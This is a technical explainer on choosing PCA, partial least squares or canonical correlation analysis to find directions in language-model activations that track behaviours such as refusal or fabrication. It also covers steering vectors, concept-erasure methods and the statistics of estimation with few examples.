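# PCA, PLS or CCA for finding the activation directions that covary with a language model's behaviour

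## Activations, behaviour scores and the three methods

Principal component analysis (PCA), partial least squares (PLS) and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) are statistical methods that reduce a table with many columns to a few weighted sums of those columns. Researchers use such methods to look for directions in a large language model's activations that covary with its behaviour, such as refusing a request or giving a false answer. PCA, a common choice, finds the directions along which the activations vary most, whatever the cause. PLS and CCA also use a measurement of the behaviour, so in principle they can find a direction that tracks the behaviour even when that direction accounts for little of the variation. Whether they do so in practice depends heavily on the amount of data, because activations have thousands of dimensions and many studies have only tens or hundreds of examples.

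### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Most researchers read activations from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studies Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model with 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. In this model, a 20-token prompt produces 520 activations of 2,304 numbers each, and a researcher has to decide which to keep.

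*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers and finds that researchers commonly record activations at every layer and compute a separate direction for each. Their choice of token position varies. Some use the last token of the prompt, some use the token that contains the answer or names the concept, and others average over all tokens (mean pooling). The last token is a natural choice because the model has by then processed the whole prompt and is about to produce its answer. Mean pooling also works outside language models. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (Lenartowicz and Plisiecki, 2026) represents each text by the average of fixed vectors for its words, then applies PLS to these averages.

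Either way, the result is a table X with n rows, one per example, and d columns, one per activation dimension. The formulas below assume that X has been centred by subtracting each column's mean. A direction is a unit vector w with d entries. The product Xw projects every activation onto that direction, giving one number per example.

### Behaviour scores

The simplest behaviour score is a yes/no label, such as 1 if the model refused and 0 if it complied. A label can describe either the prompt or the response, and a direction that tracks one may not track the other. For example, Galeone and colleagues wrote 50 questions about things that do not exist ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and 50 matched questions about real ones. A "fake or real" label would describe the question, not whether the model admits ignorance or invents a capital.

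Scores can also be graded. A person or a second model can rate a response. Wehner and colleagues describe work in which a language model is asked whether an output fits a concept, and the score comes from the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". A model can also output a number or a degree itself. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) asked models how truthful an answer was, offered seven verbal expressions as replies, and assigned the expressions evenly spaced values from −1 to 1. They averaged the values, weighting each by the probability the model gave to that expression, so the seven expressions produce a continuous score.

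If each example has one score, the scores form a column y. A researcher who measures several properties of each response, such as refusal, politeness and stated confidence, has a table Y with q columns.

### Variance, covariance, correlation and whitening

The variance of the projections measures how far they spread around their mean. It equals wᵀΣw, where Σ = XᵀX/n is the covariance matrix of the activations. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each dimension, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs of dimensions.

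The covariance of the projections with a behaviour score is wᵀXᵀy/n, where y is also centred. It is positive when examples with high projections tend to have high scores. Its size depends on the units, so doubling every activation doubles it. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on the units.

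Whitening replaces X with XΣ^(−1/2). Every direction then has variance one and orthogonal directions are uncorrelated, so a topic that dominated the activations has no more weight than any other source of variation. Whitening requires Σ to be invertible. If there are no more examples than dimensions, Σ is not invertible, because the sample activations have zero variance along some directions and no rescaling can raise that to one.

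### The three methods as optimisation problems

Written as maximisation problems, the methods look very similar. Rosipal and Krämer (2006), in *Overview and Recent Advances in Partial Least Squares*, give them in this form, with w a unit vector over activation dimensions and v a unit vector over behaviour scores:

- PCA maximises var(Xw).
- PLS maximises cov(Xw, Yv)².
- CCA maximises corr(Xw, Yv)².

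With a single score there is nothing for v to combine, and only w remains to be found. The definition of correlation links the last two methods:

cov(Xw, Yv)² = var(Xw) × corr(Xw, Yv)² × var(Yv).

PLS thus favours directions that both correlate with the behaviour and have large variance, which places it between PCA and CCA. In MLNL's *Background*, the documentation of a CCA and PLS toolkit, PLS and CCA maximise the same product wᵀXᵀYv, but PLS fixes the length of the weight vectors at one while CCA fixes the variance of the projections at one. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024) write in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* that CCA disregards the variance structure within each table and in effect works on whitened data.

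A small invented case shows how much this can matter. Suppose activations vary along two uncorrelated directions. Direction A, which mostly reflects the topic of the prompt, has variance 100 and a correlation of 0.1 with the behaviour score. Direction B has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If the score itself has variance one, its covariance with A is 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 and its covariance with B is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. The methods then return these unit vectors:

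| Method | Weight on A | Weight on B | Correlation of projections with the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| PLS | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| CCA | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

PLS puts substantial weight on B, but its projections hardly track the behaviour better than PCA's, because variation along A still dominates them. CCA does much better here, but the example assumes that every variance and covariance is known exactly. Real studies have to estimate them, and CCA needs the inverse of the estimated Σ. *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (Wang, Smallwood and colleagues, 2018), a CCA tutorial for biomedical researchers, advises that ordinary CCA gives useful results only when there are more examples than variables in the larger table. For Gemma 2-2B-it, that would mean more than 2,304 labelled examples.

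The usual solution is ridge CCA, which adds a constant to the diagonal of Σ to make it invertible. Rosipal and Krämer use a parameter γ between 0 and 1, replacing var(Xw) in the denominator of the squared correlation with (1 − γ)var(Xw) + γ, and they modify the behaviour variance in the same way. The method is CCA at γ = 0 and PLS at γ = 1, and it varies continuously in between. The choice between PLS and CCA is therefore partly a choice of how strongly to regularise.

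The methods also respond differently to preprocessing. Wang and colleagues point out that rescaling individual columns of X, for example to give each dimension variance one, changes the result of PLS but not the correlations that CCA finds. Rescaling also changes the result of PCA. Two researchers who both report "the first PLS direction" can have different vectors if only one of them standardised the activations.

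### Further components and the variants of PLS

Each method can return more than one direction. After the first, each PCA direction is the one with the greatest variance among those at right angles to the earlier ones. Most forms of PLS use deflation. *Cross decomposition*, in the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, describes the steps. The algorithm finds the first pair of weight vectors and projects the data onto them. It then regresses every column of X on the projections, subtracts the fitted part, and repeats the search on what is left.

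The PLS variants share the same first direction but differ in later ones because they deflate differently. PLS1 handles a single behaviour score. Its first direction w can be computed directly, since it is proportional to Xᵀy, the vector of covariances between each activation dimension and the score. For a yes/no label, this direction is the difference in means. PLS2 handles several scores, and at each round it removes from both X and Y whatever the current activation projections can predict. PLS-SVD does not deflate. It takes one singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance matrix XᵀY/n, which gives matched pairs of directions ordered by their covariance, and keeps the top pairs. Because this matrix has only q columns, one per score, PLS-SVD can return at most q directions with non-zero covariance, and therefore at most one for a single score.

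PLS1 can extract more directions from the same single score, but these later components may improve prediction without corresponding to separate causes. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki note that when the columns of X are correlated, PLS can need several components to recover a single linear relationship.

### Why PCA became a common choice

PCA is easy to try first because it needs no labels and every numerical library includes it. Much of its standing in work on language models comes from Zou and colleagues, who coined the term "representation engineering" for studying and controlling models through their activations. They present a model with stimuli inside a template such as "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer", record the activation at the last token, pair the activations and subtract one member of each pair from the other. The first principal component of the normalised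 differences is the "reading vector". Between 5 and 128 pairs were usually enough. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, ranking the possible answers by their projection onto this vector raised average accuracy across three Llama 2 chat models from 32.3% to between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on the stimuli.

The authors avoided labels on principle as well as for a practical reason. Labels carry the errors and biases of the people who write them, and people may be unable to label concepts that a very capable model represents better than they do.

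Zou and colleagues' use of PCA draws on more information about behaviour than the textbook method does. For functions such as honesty, they pair activations from the same text under instructions to be honest and to be dishonest, so they know which member of each pair is which. They take the difference within each pair and flip the sign of every other difference before applying PCA. Otherwise, the differences would share a common mean, the shift from dishonest to honest, which PCA's centring step would subtract. Flipping the signs makes this shift the main source of variance. The prompt design therefore provides much of the information that labels provide in PLS. The procedure also uses a few labelled examples to fix the sign of the vector and to choose the layer.

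PCA is still used, sometimes with labels added later. To find the direction that separates two languages, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) fits PCA to centred last-token activations, keeps 150 components, and selects the one with the largest standardised difference between the languages. Because this procedure can only return a single principal component, it captures only part of a difference that is spread over several.

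### The case for replacing it

PCA may miss a behaviour that accounts for very little of the variance in activations, most of which can come from topic, length, style and other nuisance factors. Wehner and colleagues report the criticism that even when PCA is applied to differences between positive and negative examples, the direction of highest variance need not be the one that separates them. Zou and colleagues found that a small fraction of their runs did much worse than average, and they attributed this to random samples of stimuli in which the first component had captured a superficial feature.

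scikit-learn's *Principal Component Regression vs Partial Least Squares Regression* reproduces the problem with 500 points in two dimensions. The target is the projection onto the direction of lower variance, plus noise. Predicting it on held-out points from one PCA component gives an R² (the share of the target's variance that the prediction explains) of −0.026, which is worse than guessing the mean every time. One PLS component gives 0.658. Two PCA components give 0.673, but in two dimensions they contain all the data, so nothing has been left out. The example counts against taking the first principal component as the behaviour's direction. It says less about keeping many components and choosing among them with labels, and it has far more examples than dimensions, which is the reverse of the situation with activations.

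### Detecting, describing and changing a behaviour

The best direction depends on what it is for. A researcher who wants to detect the behaviour needs a filter, which is the set of weights that best predicts the behaviour scores of new examples from their activations. Someone else may want to describe how activations shift when the behaviour changes, and that shift is called a pattern. The two can differ even in a simple case. If one dimension carries the behaviour plus the topic and a second carries only the topic, the best filter subtracts the second from the first to remove the topic. The pattern lies entirely along the first dimension, because the second does not change with the behaviour.

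Testing whether a direction can change the behaviour requires steering, in which the researcher adds the direction to the activations while the model runs and checks whether its responses differ. Zou and colleagues distinguish correlation experiments, which measure prediction accuracy, from manipulation experiments, which test for a causal effect. They warn that a direction good for reading a concept may not be good for controlling it.

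Galeone and colleagues found that, from layer 5 of Gemma 2-2B-it onwards, a linear classifier perfectly separated questions about fake and real entities on held-out examples, as did the difference in means between the two groups. Yet adding that difference to the activations made the model refuse less and invent more. A second direction, built from the model's output vocabulary and nearly at right angles to the first, also detected fake entities almost perfectly, and adding it cut fabrication from about 70% to about 40%. Many directions can evidently serve as detectors, so high accuracy does not identify one that controls the behaviour. The labels described the question and not the response, which may explain part of the gap between detection and control. For another behaviour, wrapping JSON output in markdown code fences, a single direction separated fenced from unfenced output, and adding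 it removed the fences every time.

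## What the methods compute when the behaviour is a single score

Many studies of activations have one behaviour score per example, often only a label for whether the model refused. PLS and CCA then have closed-form solutions, and researchers already compute both under other names. The solutions depend on the covariance matrix Σ of the activations and the vector σ = Xᵀy/n, whose d entries are the covariances between each activation dimension and the score.

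### PLS and the difference in means

The projections Xw have covariance wᵀσ with the score. For unit vectors w, this covariance is largest when w points along σ, so the first PLS direction is σ divided by its length. Computing it takes one pass through the data and no matrix inversion. If xᵢ is the activation of example i, yᵢ is its score and ȳ is the average score, then σ is the average of (yᵢ − ȳ)xᵢ over all examples. Examples with extreme scores therefore have the most influence, and examples with an average score have none.

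For a yes/no label, let p be the fraction of examples labelled 1, and let m₁ and m₀ be the mean activations with and without the behaviour. The covariance is the mean of the product minus the product of the means:

σ = p m₁ − p(p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

When the score records only whether the model refused, σ, the covariance between the activations and the score, is the difference in means multiplied by a number, so having few refusals in the data changes the length of σ but not its direction. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, shows that for any number of classes, the covariance between the activations and membership of a class equals the share of examples in that class times the difference between the class mean and the overall mean.

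When the score is a yes/no label, such as whether the model refused or complied, the first PLS direction is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) defines a steering vector as this difference and notes that existing steering methods often start from it. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compares four recipes for steering vectors, and the first, contrastive activation addition, is the mean difference between paired positive and negative examples. For a single yes/no label, replacing PCA with one-component PLS therefore means replacing it with the difference in means. PLS gives a less familiar result when the score is graded, when there are several scores, or when the researcher extracts more than one component.

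The identity holds only for activations in their original units. If a researcher first divides each dimension by its standard deviation, PLS returns the vector of correlations between the dimensions and the score.

### CCA and least squares

CCA maximises (wᵀσ)²/(wᵀΣw). The variance of the score also belongs in the denominator, but it does not depend on w. Substituting u = Σ^(1/2)w turns the expression into (uᵀΣ^(−1/2)σ)²/(uᵀu), which is the PLS problem for whitened activations. The solution is u ∝ Σ^(−1/2)σ, and converting back gives

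w ∝ Σ⁻¹σ.

With one score, CCA gives the same vector as ordinary least squares regression, up to its length. The weights b that minimise the squared error between Xb and y satisfy XᵀXb = Xᵀy, or Σb = σ after dividing by n.

For a yes/no label, CCA finds the same direction as linear discriminant analysis, a classifier with weights Σ_W⁻¹(m₁ − m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the mean activations of the "yes" and "no" groups and Σ_W is the covariance within each group. CCA uses the total covariance instead, which is Σ = Σ_W + p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)(m₁ − m₀)ᵀ, where p is the fraction of "yes" examples. The extra term adds variance only along the difference in means, so Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀) differs from the discriminant weights in length but not in direction.

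Researchers who train linear classifiers on activations (known as probes) more often use logistic regression, which minimises a different loss and generally gives a somewhat different vector. However, Im and Li show that the first gradient step from zero weights gives a direction close to the difference in means. At zero weights the classifier assigns every example a probability of one half, so the first update is proportional to the sum of (yᵢ − ½)xᵢ, which points along σ when the two groups are equally large. Later updates take account of the correlations between dimensions and move the weights away from this direction. A probe trained for only a few steps can therefore be closer to the PLS direction than a fully trained one.

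PLS and CCA give the same direction when σ is an eigenvector of Σ, because multiplying σ by Σ⁻¹ then changes only its length. This is always true if the activations have equal variance in every direction. If σ lies along the first principal component, PCA gives the same direction too.

### The range between CCA and PLS

Ridge CCA uses the same weights as ridge regression, (Σ + λI)⁻¹σ, where I is the identity matrix and λ is the constant added to the diagonal. Setting λ = 0 gives CCA. As λ grows, Σ becomes negligible next to λI, whose inverse only rescales σ, so the direction approaches that of PLS. Rosipal and Krämer cover the same range with a parameter γ, where λ = γ/(1 − γ) for a single score.

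Ridge CCA gives the i-th principal component of the activations the weight σᵢ/(sᵢ + λ), where sᵢ is the component's variance and σᵢ is its covariance with the score. If sᵢ is much larger than λ, this is close to the CCA weight, σᵢ/sᵢ. If sᵢ is much smaller than λ, it is close to σᵢ/λ, so the relative weights of such components are nearly the same as in PLS. A single value of λ can therefore make ridge CCA act like CCA on high-variance components and like PLS on low-variance ones.

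In an invented example with two activation dimensions, the variances are 100 and 1, the covariance is 3, and the behaviour score equals the second dimension. The covariances of the two dimensions with the score are then σ = (3, 1), and ridge CCA with penalty λ gives a direction proportional to (3λ, 91 + λ).

| Method | Direction | Correlation of projections with the score |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | (0.9995, 0.03) | 0.30 |
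| PLS | (0.95, 0.32) | 0.33 |
| Ridge CCA, λ = 100 | (0.84, 0.54) | 0.36 |
| Ridge CCA, λ = 10 | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.56 |
| Ridge CCA, λ = 1 | (0.03, 0.9995) | 0.96 |
| CCA | (0, 1) | 1.00 |

As in the earlier example with directions A and B, PLS barely beats PCA at tracking the score. The row for λ = 10 shows that comparing directions by the angle between them can mislead. That direction has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the CCA direction, but its correlation with the score is only 0.56. Its weight on the first dimension is only 0.28, but that dimension has a standard deviation of 10, so it still dominates the projections.

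### Pattern and filter

PLS does worse than CCA in the table because the table compares correlations, which CCA maximises. PLS instead finds the direction in which the activations shift, on average, as the score changes. When the score in the example rises by one, the second dimension rises by one, and the first rises by three on average (its covariance with the score divided by the score's variance). The PLS direction is therefore (3, 1), which is the pattern. CCA's (0, 1) is the filter, because projecting the activations onto it gives the score exactly.

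Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, derived the relation for brain recordings, where researchers had been treating classifier weights as maps of where a signal comes from. They proved that a filter w has the pattern Σw, divided by the variance of the filter's output. Substituting the CCA solution w = Σ⁻¹σ into Σw gives ΣΣ⁻¹σ = σ. With a single score, the PLS direction is therefore the pattern of the CCA filter, and a researcher with a good estimate of Σ can convert either into the other.

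A filter can put large weights on dimensions that contain no signal if they help cancel noise. In one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two groups have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel differs between them. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), with more weight on the uninformative channel because adding it cancels noise in the first. The classifier's output correlates with the group label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone, which is what PLS would return. The pattern is therefore only slightly worse than the filter as a detector here. It was much worse in the previous example, where it pointed mostly along a dimension with a lot of unrelated variance.

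Their simulation had 64 channels, 1,000 measurements per dataset and 100 datasets. A signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor that partly overlapped with it 60%, and noise the remaining 30%. The covariances between the channels and the label had a correlation of at least 0.96 with the signal's true pattern. For the weights of an unpenalised logistic regression, the correlation was only 0.44. A penalty on squared weights raised this to 0.76, as one would expect if the penalty moves the weights towards the pattern. Using correlations instead of covariances, as PLS does after standardising each channel, gave 0.87, because the distractor had raised the variance of some channels that carried the signal and so lowered their correlations with the label. The simulation had about 16 measurements per channel, while studies of activations often have fewer examples than dimensions.

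Researchers who study brain data now routinely convert filters into patterns. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* multiplies the weights of a support vector machine, another linear classifier, by the covariance matrix before interpreting them. *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials* treats CCA coefficients as filters and inverts their matrix to obtain patterns.

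The weakness of a pattern is that it includes anything that happens to vary with the score. In the two-dimensional example, σ = (3, 1) could arise because the behaviour shifts both dimensions, or because prompts on one topic, which mainly affects the first dimension, tended to receive higher scores. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that no linear method they consider can separate processes that are correlated in the data. Better prompts can help, for instance a set in which each topic appears equally often with and without the behaviour.

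Which of the two vectors to add to activations when steering depends on how the model's later layers respond, so the algebra does not determine the choice.

### Later PLS components

After finding the first direction, PLS1 deflates the activations and computes a new covariance vector from the remainder. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, the second weight vector is (−0.32, 0.95), which is at right angles to the first.

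The weight vectors of PLS1 are always at right angles to one another. The first lies along σ, so every later weight vector w satisfies wᵀσ = 0. Projections of the original activations onto the second weight vector therefore have no covariance with the score, while projections of the deflated activations onto the same vector correlate with the score at 0.94. Getting those latter projections from the original activations requires an adjusted vector, here about (−0.03, 1.00). PLS software commonly returns both the raw and the adjusted weights, so "the second PLS direction" can mean a vector whose projections of the original activations have a correlation of 0 with the score, or one whose projections have a correlation of 0.94.

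Regressing the score on both sets of projections gives combined weights of (0, 1), the CCA solution. In general, PLS regression with one component predicts from the pattern, and with enough components it becomes ordinary least squares. The number of components therefore plays a similar role to λ, with few components staying close to PLS's covariance vector and many approaching CCA. If PLS predicts a behaviour well from ten components, the vector it uses is a partly regularised filter, which may look quite unlike the difference in means.

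### Several scores

With several scores, each column of the cross-covariance matrix is the vector σ for one score. *PLS-based approach for fair representation learning* (2025) gives the first PLS weight vector as the leading eigenvector of XᵀYYᵀX. For one score, this matrix is a multiple of σσᵀ, whose only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue is σ. For several scores, the leading eigenvector is a weighted sum of the columns, dominated by the scores with large covariances. A rating on a scale from 0 to 100 will outweigh the same rating on a scale from 0 to 1, so it makes sense to standardise the scores first.

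*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) notes that PLS-SVD decomposes the cross-covariance matrix as PCA decomposes the covariance matrix. CCA can use the same decomposition after whitening. *Spectral Thresholds in Correlated Spiked Models* (2025) describes CCA as working from the cross-covariance matrix multiplied on each side by the inverse square root of the covariance of the data table on that side.

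When the behaviour is a class label, such as the reason for a refusal, and the classes are equally common, the columns of the cross-covariance matrix are proportional to the mean activations of the classes minus the overall mean. PLS-SVD is then PCA on the class means. Averaging removes much of the nuisance variation within classes, so this PCA targets the differences between classes far more closely than PCA on single activations does.

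Extra scores help if they are noisy measurements of the same behaviour, because PLS can pool them. They can do harm if the researcher cares about only one of them. For example, a researcher who studies refusal and adds scores for politeness and length may get a first direction that mostly reflects length.

### PCA on paired differences

Much of the work on language models applies PCA to differences between paired positive and negative examples. Let μ be the mean of these differences. When each pair has one positive and one negative example, μ equals the difference between the positive and negative means, so PLS would return the same direction. Whether PCA can find this direction depends on whether the software subtracts μ first.

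Honeine (2014) shows in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* that PCA decomposes C + μμᵀ without centring and C alone with centring, where C is the covariance matrix and μ is the mean. The mean shift therefore adds ‖μ‖² to the apparent variance along μ only when the data are uncentred. Centred PCA finds the direction along which the differences vary most from pair to pair, and that direction could easily reflect a nuisance factor.

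Suppose the differences have variance 4 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, with no covariance between them, and that the behaviour shifts activations by μ = (0, 3). The mean square is 4 along the first dimension and 1 + 9 = 10 along the second, so uncentred PCA returns (0, 1), the direction of the shift. Centred PCA uses only the variances, 4 and 1, so it returns (1, 0), which is perpendicular to the shift. If the shift is only (0, 1.5), the mean square along the second dimension is 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, and uncentred PCA also returns (1, 0). The mean of the differences points along (0, 1) for both shifts.

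More data would not help PCA in the last case, because C is a property of the population and the variance of 4 stays the same however many pairs there are. The error in the mean does shrink, and with 100 pairs its standard deviation along the first dimension is √(4/100) = 0.2, compared with a shift of 1.5. Uncentred PCA works only if the shift is large relative to the spread of individual differences. For the mean, it is enough that the shift is large relative to that spread divided by the square root of the number of pairs.

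When the shift is large, the first component of uncentred PCA can point in almost the same direction as the mean. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022), which is not about language models, reports that the two were almost collinear in practice.

Im and Li use an idealised case to argue against PCA. If every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector μ, the mean of the differences is exactly μ, while the first principal component does not exist because the differences have no variance. This is true of centred PCA, but uncentred PCA would decompose μμᵀ and recover the direction of μ. Im and Li also plotted activations from pairs of answers about corrigibility (whether a model accepts correction) and found that the positive and negative groups differed along a line nearly perpendicular to the PCA direction. In most of their tests, PCA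 on differences also steered worse than the mean. These results are good evidence against PCA as they define it, but weaker evidence against versions that keep the mean.

For functions such as honesty, Zou and colleagues flip the signs of some differences, which keeps centring from removing the mean difference's contribution to PCA. Flipping leaves the average of each difference times its own transpose unchanged and brings the mean close to zero, so centred PCA on the flipped differences is nearly the same as uncentred PCA on the original ones. They also scale each difference before PCA, which limits the influence of pairs that are unusually far apart.

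Flipping also makes it easy to compare PCA with PLS on the same data. The behaviour score can be a column that records +1 for each unflipped difference and −1 for each flipped one. If there are equal numbers of each, the covariance between the flipped differences and this column is exactly μ. PLS uses the column and returns the shift directly, whereas PCA ignores it and finds the shift only if the shift is large.

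The members of a pair also need to share their nuisance variation. If the pairs are random, the covariance of the differences is 2Σ, and PCA returns the same directions as on the original activations. Matched pairs, such as the same text under two different instructions, cancel most of the variation due to topic. Matching also helps the difference in means, because both groups then contain the same topics.

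Im and Li prove that, of all constant steering vectors, the mean of the differences brings the negative activations closest to their positive partners in mean squared distance. This follows from the fact that a mean minimises squared error, and it holds for any distribution with finite means. The criterion concerns only distances between activations, so it does not guarantee that this vector changes the model's responses more than another would.

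### Erasing a concept

The choice between PLS and CCA also arises when researchers remove information from activations, for example to test whether a model relies on it. *LEACE* proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation, which is equivalent to every activation dimension having zero covariance with the label. To erase a single score, a linear map must therefore send σ to zero. Many maps do this, and they differ in how much else they change.

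Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) introduced Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL) in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*. Like PLS-SVD, SAL takes the singular vectors of the cross-covariance matrix, but it then projects the activations onto the directions that covary least with the concept. They chose covariance over correlation to preserve the scale of the activations. For a yes/no label, SAL removes the component of each activation along the difference between the two classes' mean activations.

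LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, whitens the activations, removes the direction that covaries with the concept, and reverses the whitening. For a single score and centred activations, its formula simplifies to

x → x − σ(wᵀx)/(wᵀσ), where w = Σ⁻¹σ.

LEACE uses the CCA filter w to measure how much of the concept an activation contains, then subtracts that amount along the PLS pattern σ. SAL uses σ for both steps.

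In the example with σ = (3, 1), SAL and LEACE both reduce the covariance with the score to zero, but SAL removes much more of the variance. SAL removes everything along (0.95, 0.32), including the unrelated variation in the first dimension, and leaves 9.1 of the original total variance of 101. LEACE turns an activation (a, b) into (a − 3b, 0), which leaves 91. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that the two approaches are the same when activations have mean zero and an identity covariance matrix, in which case projecting out the difference in means is already optimal.

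*LEACE* includes a comparison on language models. The experiment erased part-of-speech information (whether a token is a noun, a verb and so on) from the input to every layer, then measured how well the models predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better).

| Model | No erasure | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
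| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Erasing random directions instead hardly affected these models. SAL did more damage than LEACE in all seven models tested, and the paper concludes that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated how much the models depend on parts of speech. Part of the gap may have arisen because the SAL baseline also lacked the constant term that LEACE uses to preserve the mean activation. The experiment had about four million tokens for estimating Σ, and a researcher with 200 labelled prompts could not whiten nearly as accurately.

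SAL was more stable than LEACE in one respect, because it can never make an activation longer. In the two-dimensional example, LEACE turns (0, 1) into (−3, 0). With LEACE, activations at certain layers of some models grew until the computation failed. The remedy was to mix the LEACE and SAL projections whenever the total variance would otherwise have increased, which is again a compromise between using Σ⁻¹ and leaving it out.

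Centring probably affected one of the SAL results too. Shao and colleagues removed gender information from the vectors of 15,000 words. Removing one direction left a linear classifier's accuracy unchanged, and removing a second reduced it to 50.2%, close to chance. With two classes and centred data, the cross-covariance matrix has only one direction with non-zero covariance, so removing the first direction should have been enough. A likely explanation is that the data were not fully centred, and the first singular vector followed the overall mean of the word vectors while the second followed the difference between the groups.

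## Theory of estimation with few samples and many dimensions

The formulas above assume that the covariance matrix Σ and the covariance vector σ are known, but a researcher has to estimate both from n examples. For activations with d = 4,096 dimensions, σ has 4,096 entries and Σ has about 8.4 million distinct ones. Textbook theory is a poor guide to a study with 200 prompts, because it holds d fixed and lets n grow until the estimates converge and each method finds its true direction.

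Statisticians therefore also study a limit in which n and d grow together at a fixed ratio d/n. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) lists three problems with PCA in this regime: the sample variances of the components spread out, the largest ones are too large, and the leading directions can stay at an angle to the true ones however large n becomes. The third problem is perhaps the least widely recognised, and it matters most to anyone who wants the direction itself.

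### The difference in means in 4,096 dimensions

In a hypothetical case, activations have d = 4,096 dimensions, with independent noise of variance one in each. Half the examples show the behaviour, and the true means of the two classes are four noise standard deviations apart.

For a yes/no label, the first PLS direction is the difference in means. Each class mean averages n/2 activations, so its error has variance 2/n in every dimension, and the error in the difference has variance 4/n. Over all dimensions, the squared length of the error is about 4d/n. In so many dimensions the error is nearly at right angles to the true difference, whose squared length is 16, so the squared cosine between the estimate and the truth is about

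cos² = 16/(16 + 4d/n).

With 200 examples, 4d/n is 82 and the cosine is 0.40. With 2,000 examples it is 0.81.

A cosine of 0.40 is about 25 times the 0.016 typical of a random direction in this space. A classifier with its threshold halfway between the projected class means would label 97.7% of new examples correctly using the true direction, 95% using the estimate from 2,000 examples and 79% using the estimate from 200. Detection accuracy therefore falls proportionally less than the cosine does.

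The estimate also cannot get much better without more data. PCA, PLS and ridge CCA all return weighted sums of the sample activations, and in this case no weighted sum of 200 activations has a cosine above 0.45 with the true direction.

Along the direction estimated from 200 examples, the two groups are 9.9 standard deviations apart in the training data but only 1.6 apart in new data. If the researcher shuffled the labels at random and recomputed the direction from the difference in means, the groups would still be about 9.1 standard deviations apart in the training data. A plot of training activations along a PLS direction is therefore almost no evidence that the direction is real.

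### The threshold for PCA

PCA doesn't use labels, so it can detect the true direction only from the extra variance that the behaviour creates. Each class mean is 2 units from the overall mean, which adds 2² = 4 to the variance along the true direction, making it 5 there and 1 in every other direction. Statisticians call this a spiked covariance model, with a spike of size θ = 4.

If the activations were pure noise with a variance of 1 in every direction, the first principal component of n = 200 examples in d = 4,096 dimensions would still have a sample variance of about (1 + √(d/n))² = 30.5. This is because PCA searches all 4,096 dimensions for the direction along which the 200 points happen to spread the most.

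Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, showed that a true spike stands out from this noise only when the variance along it exceeds 1 + √(d/n), which means θ must exceed √(d/n). The largest sample variance then separates from the rest and converges to (1 + θ)(1 + d/(nθ)), whereas below the threshold it converges to the same value as for pure noise. Their proof covers complex Gaussian data with at least as many examples as dimensions, and they conjectured the same threshold for real data. *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* extended the analysis to real data that need not be Gaussian.

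In the invented case, the threshold √(d/n) is 4.5 at n = 200. This is more than 4, so the first principal component carries no information about the behaviour. PCA needs more than 256 examples to detect any signal. At n = 2,000 the threshold is 1.4, and the first component has a sample variance of 7.6. The largest variance that noise produces is 5.9, and the true variance is 5.

The angle follows a similar rule. Léger and Chatelain (2025), in *High-Dimensional Partial Least Squares*, restate the standard formula, which for a spike of size θ above the threshold is

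cos² = (1 − d/(nθ²)) / (1 + d/(nθ)).

This gives a cosine of 0.76 at n = 2,000. The squared cosine for the difference in means can be rewritten as 1/(1 + d/(nθ)), and PCA's is this multiplied by 1 − d/(nθ²). The extra factor arises because PCA ignores the labels. At 2,000 examples it is 0.87, a modest loss.

Labels help most with behaviours that barely shift the activations, because the number of examples PCA needs grows as 1/θ². If the class means were 2 apart, θ would be 1 and PCA would find nothing until n passed 4,096, when the difference in means would already have a cosine of 0.71 with the true direction. If the means were 1 apart, PCA would need more than 65,536 examples, and with that many the difference in means would have a cosine of 0.89.

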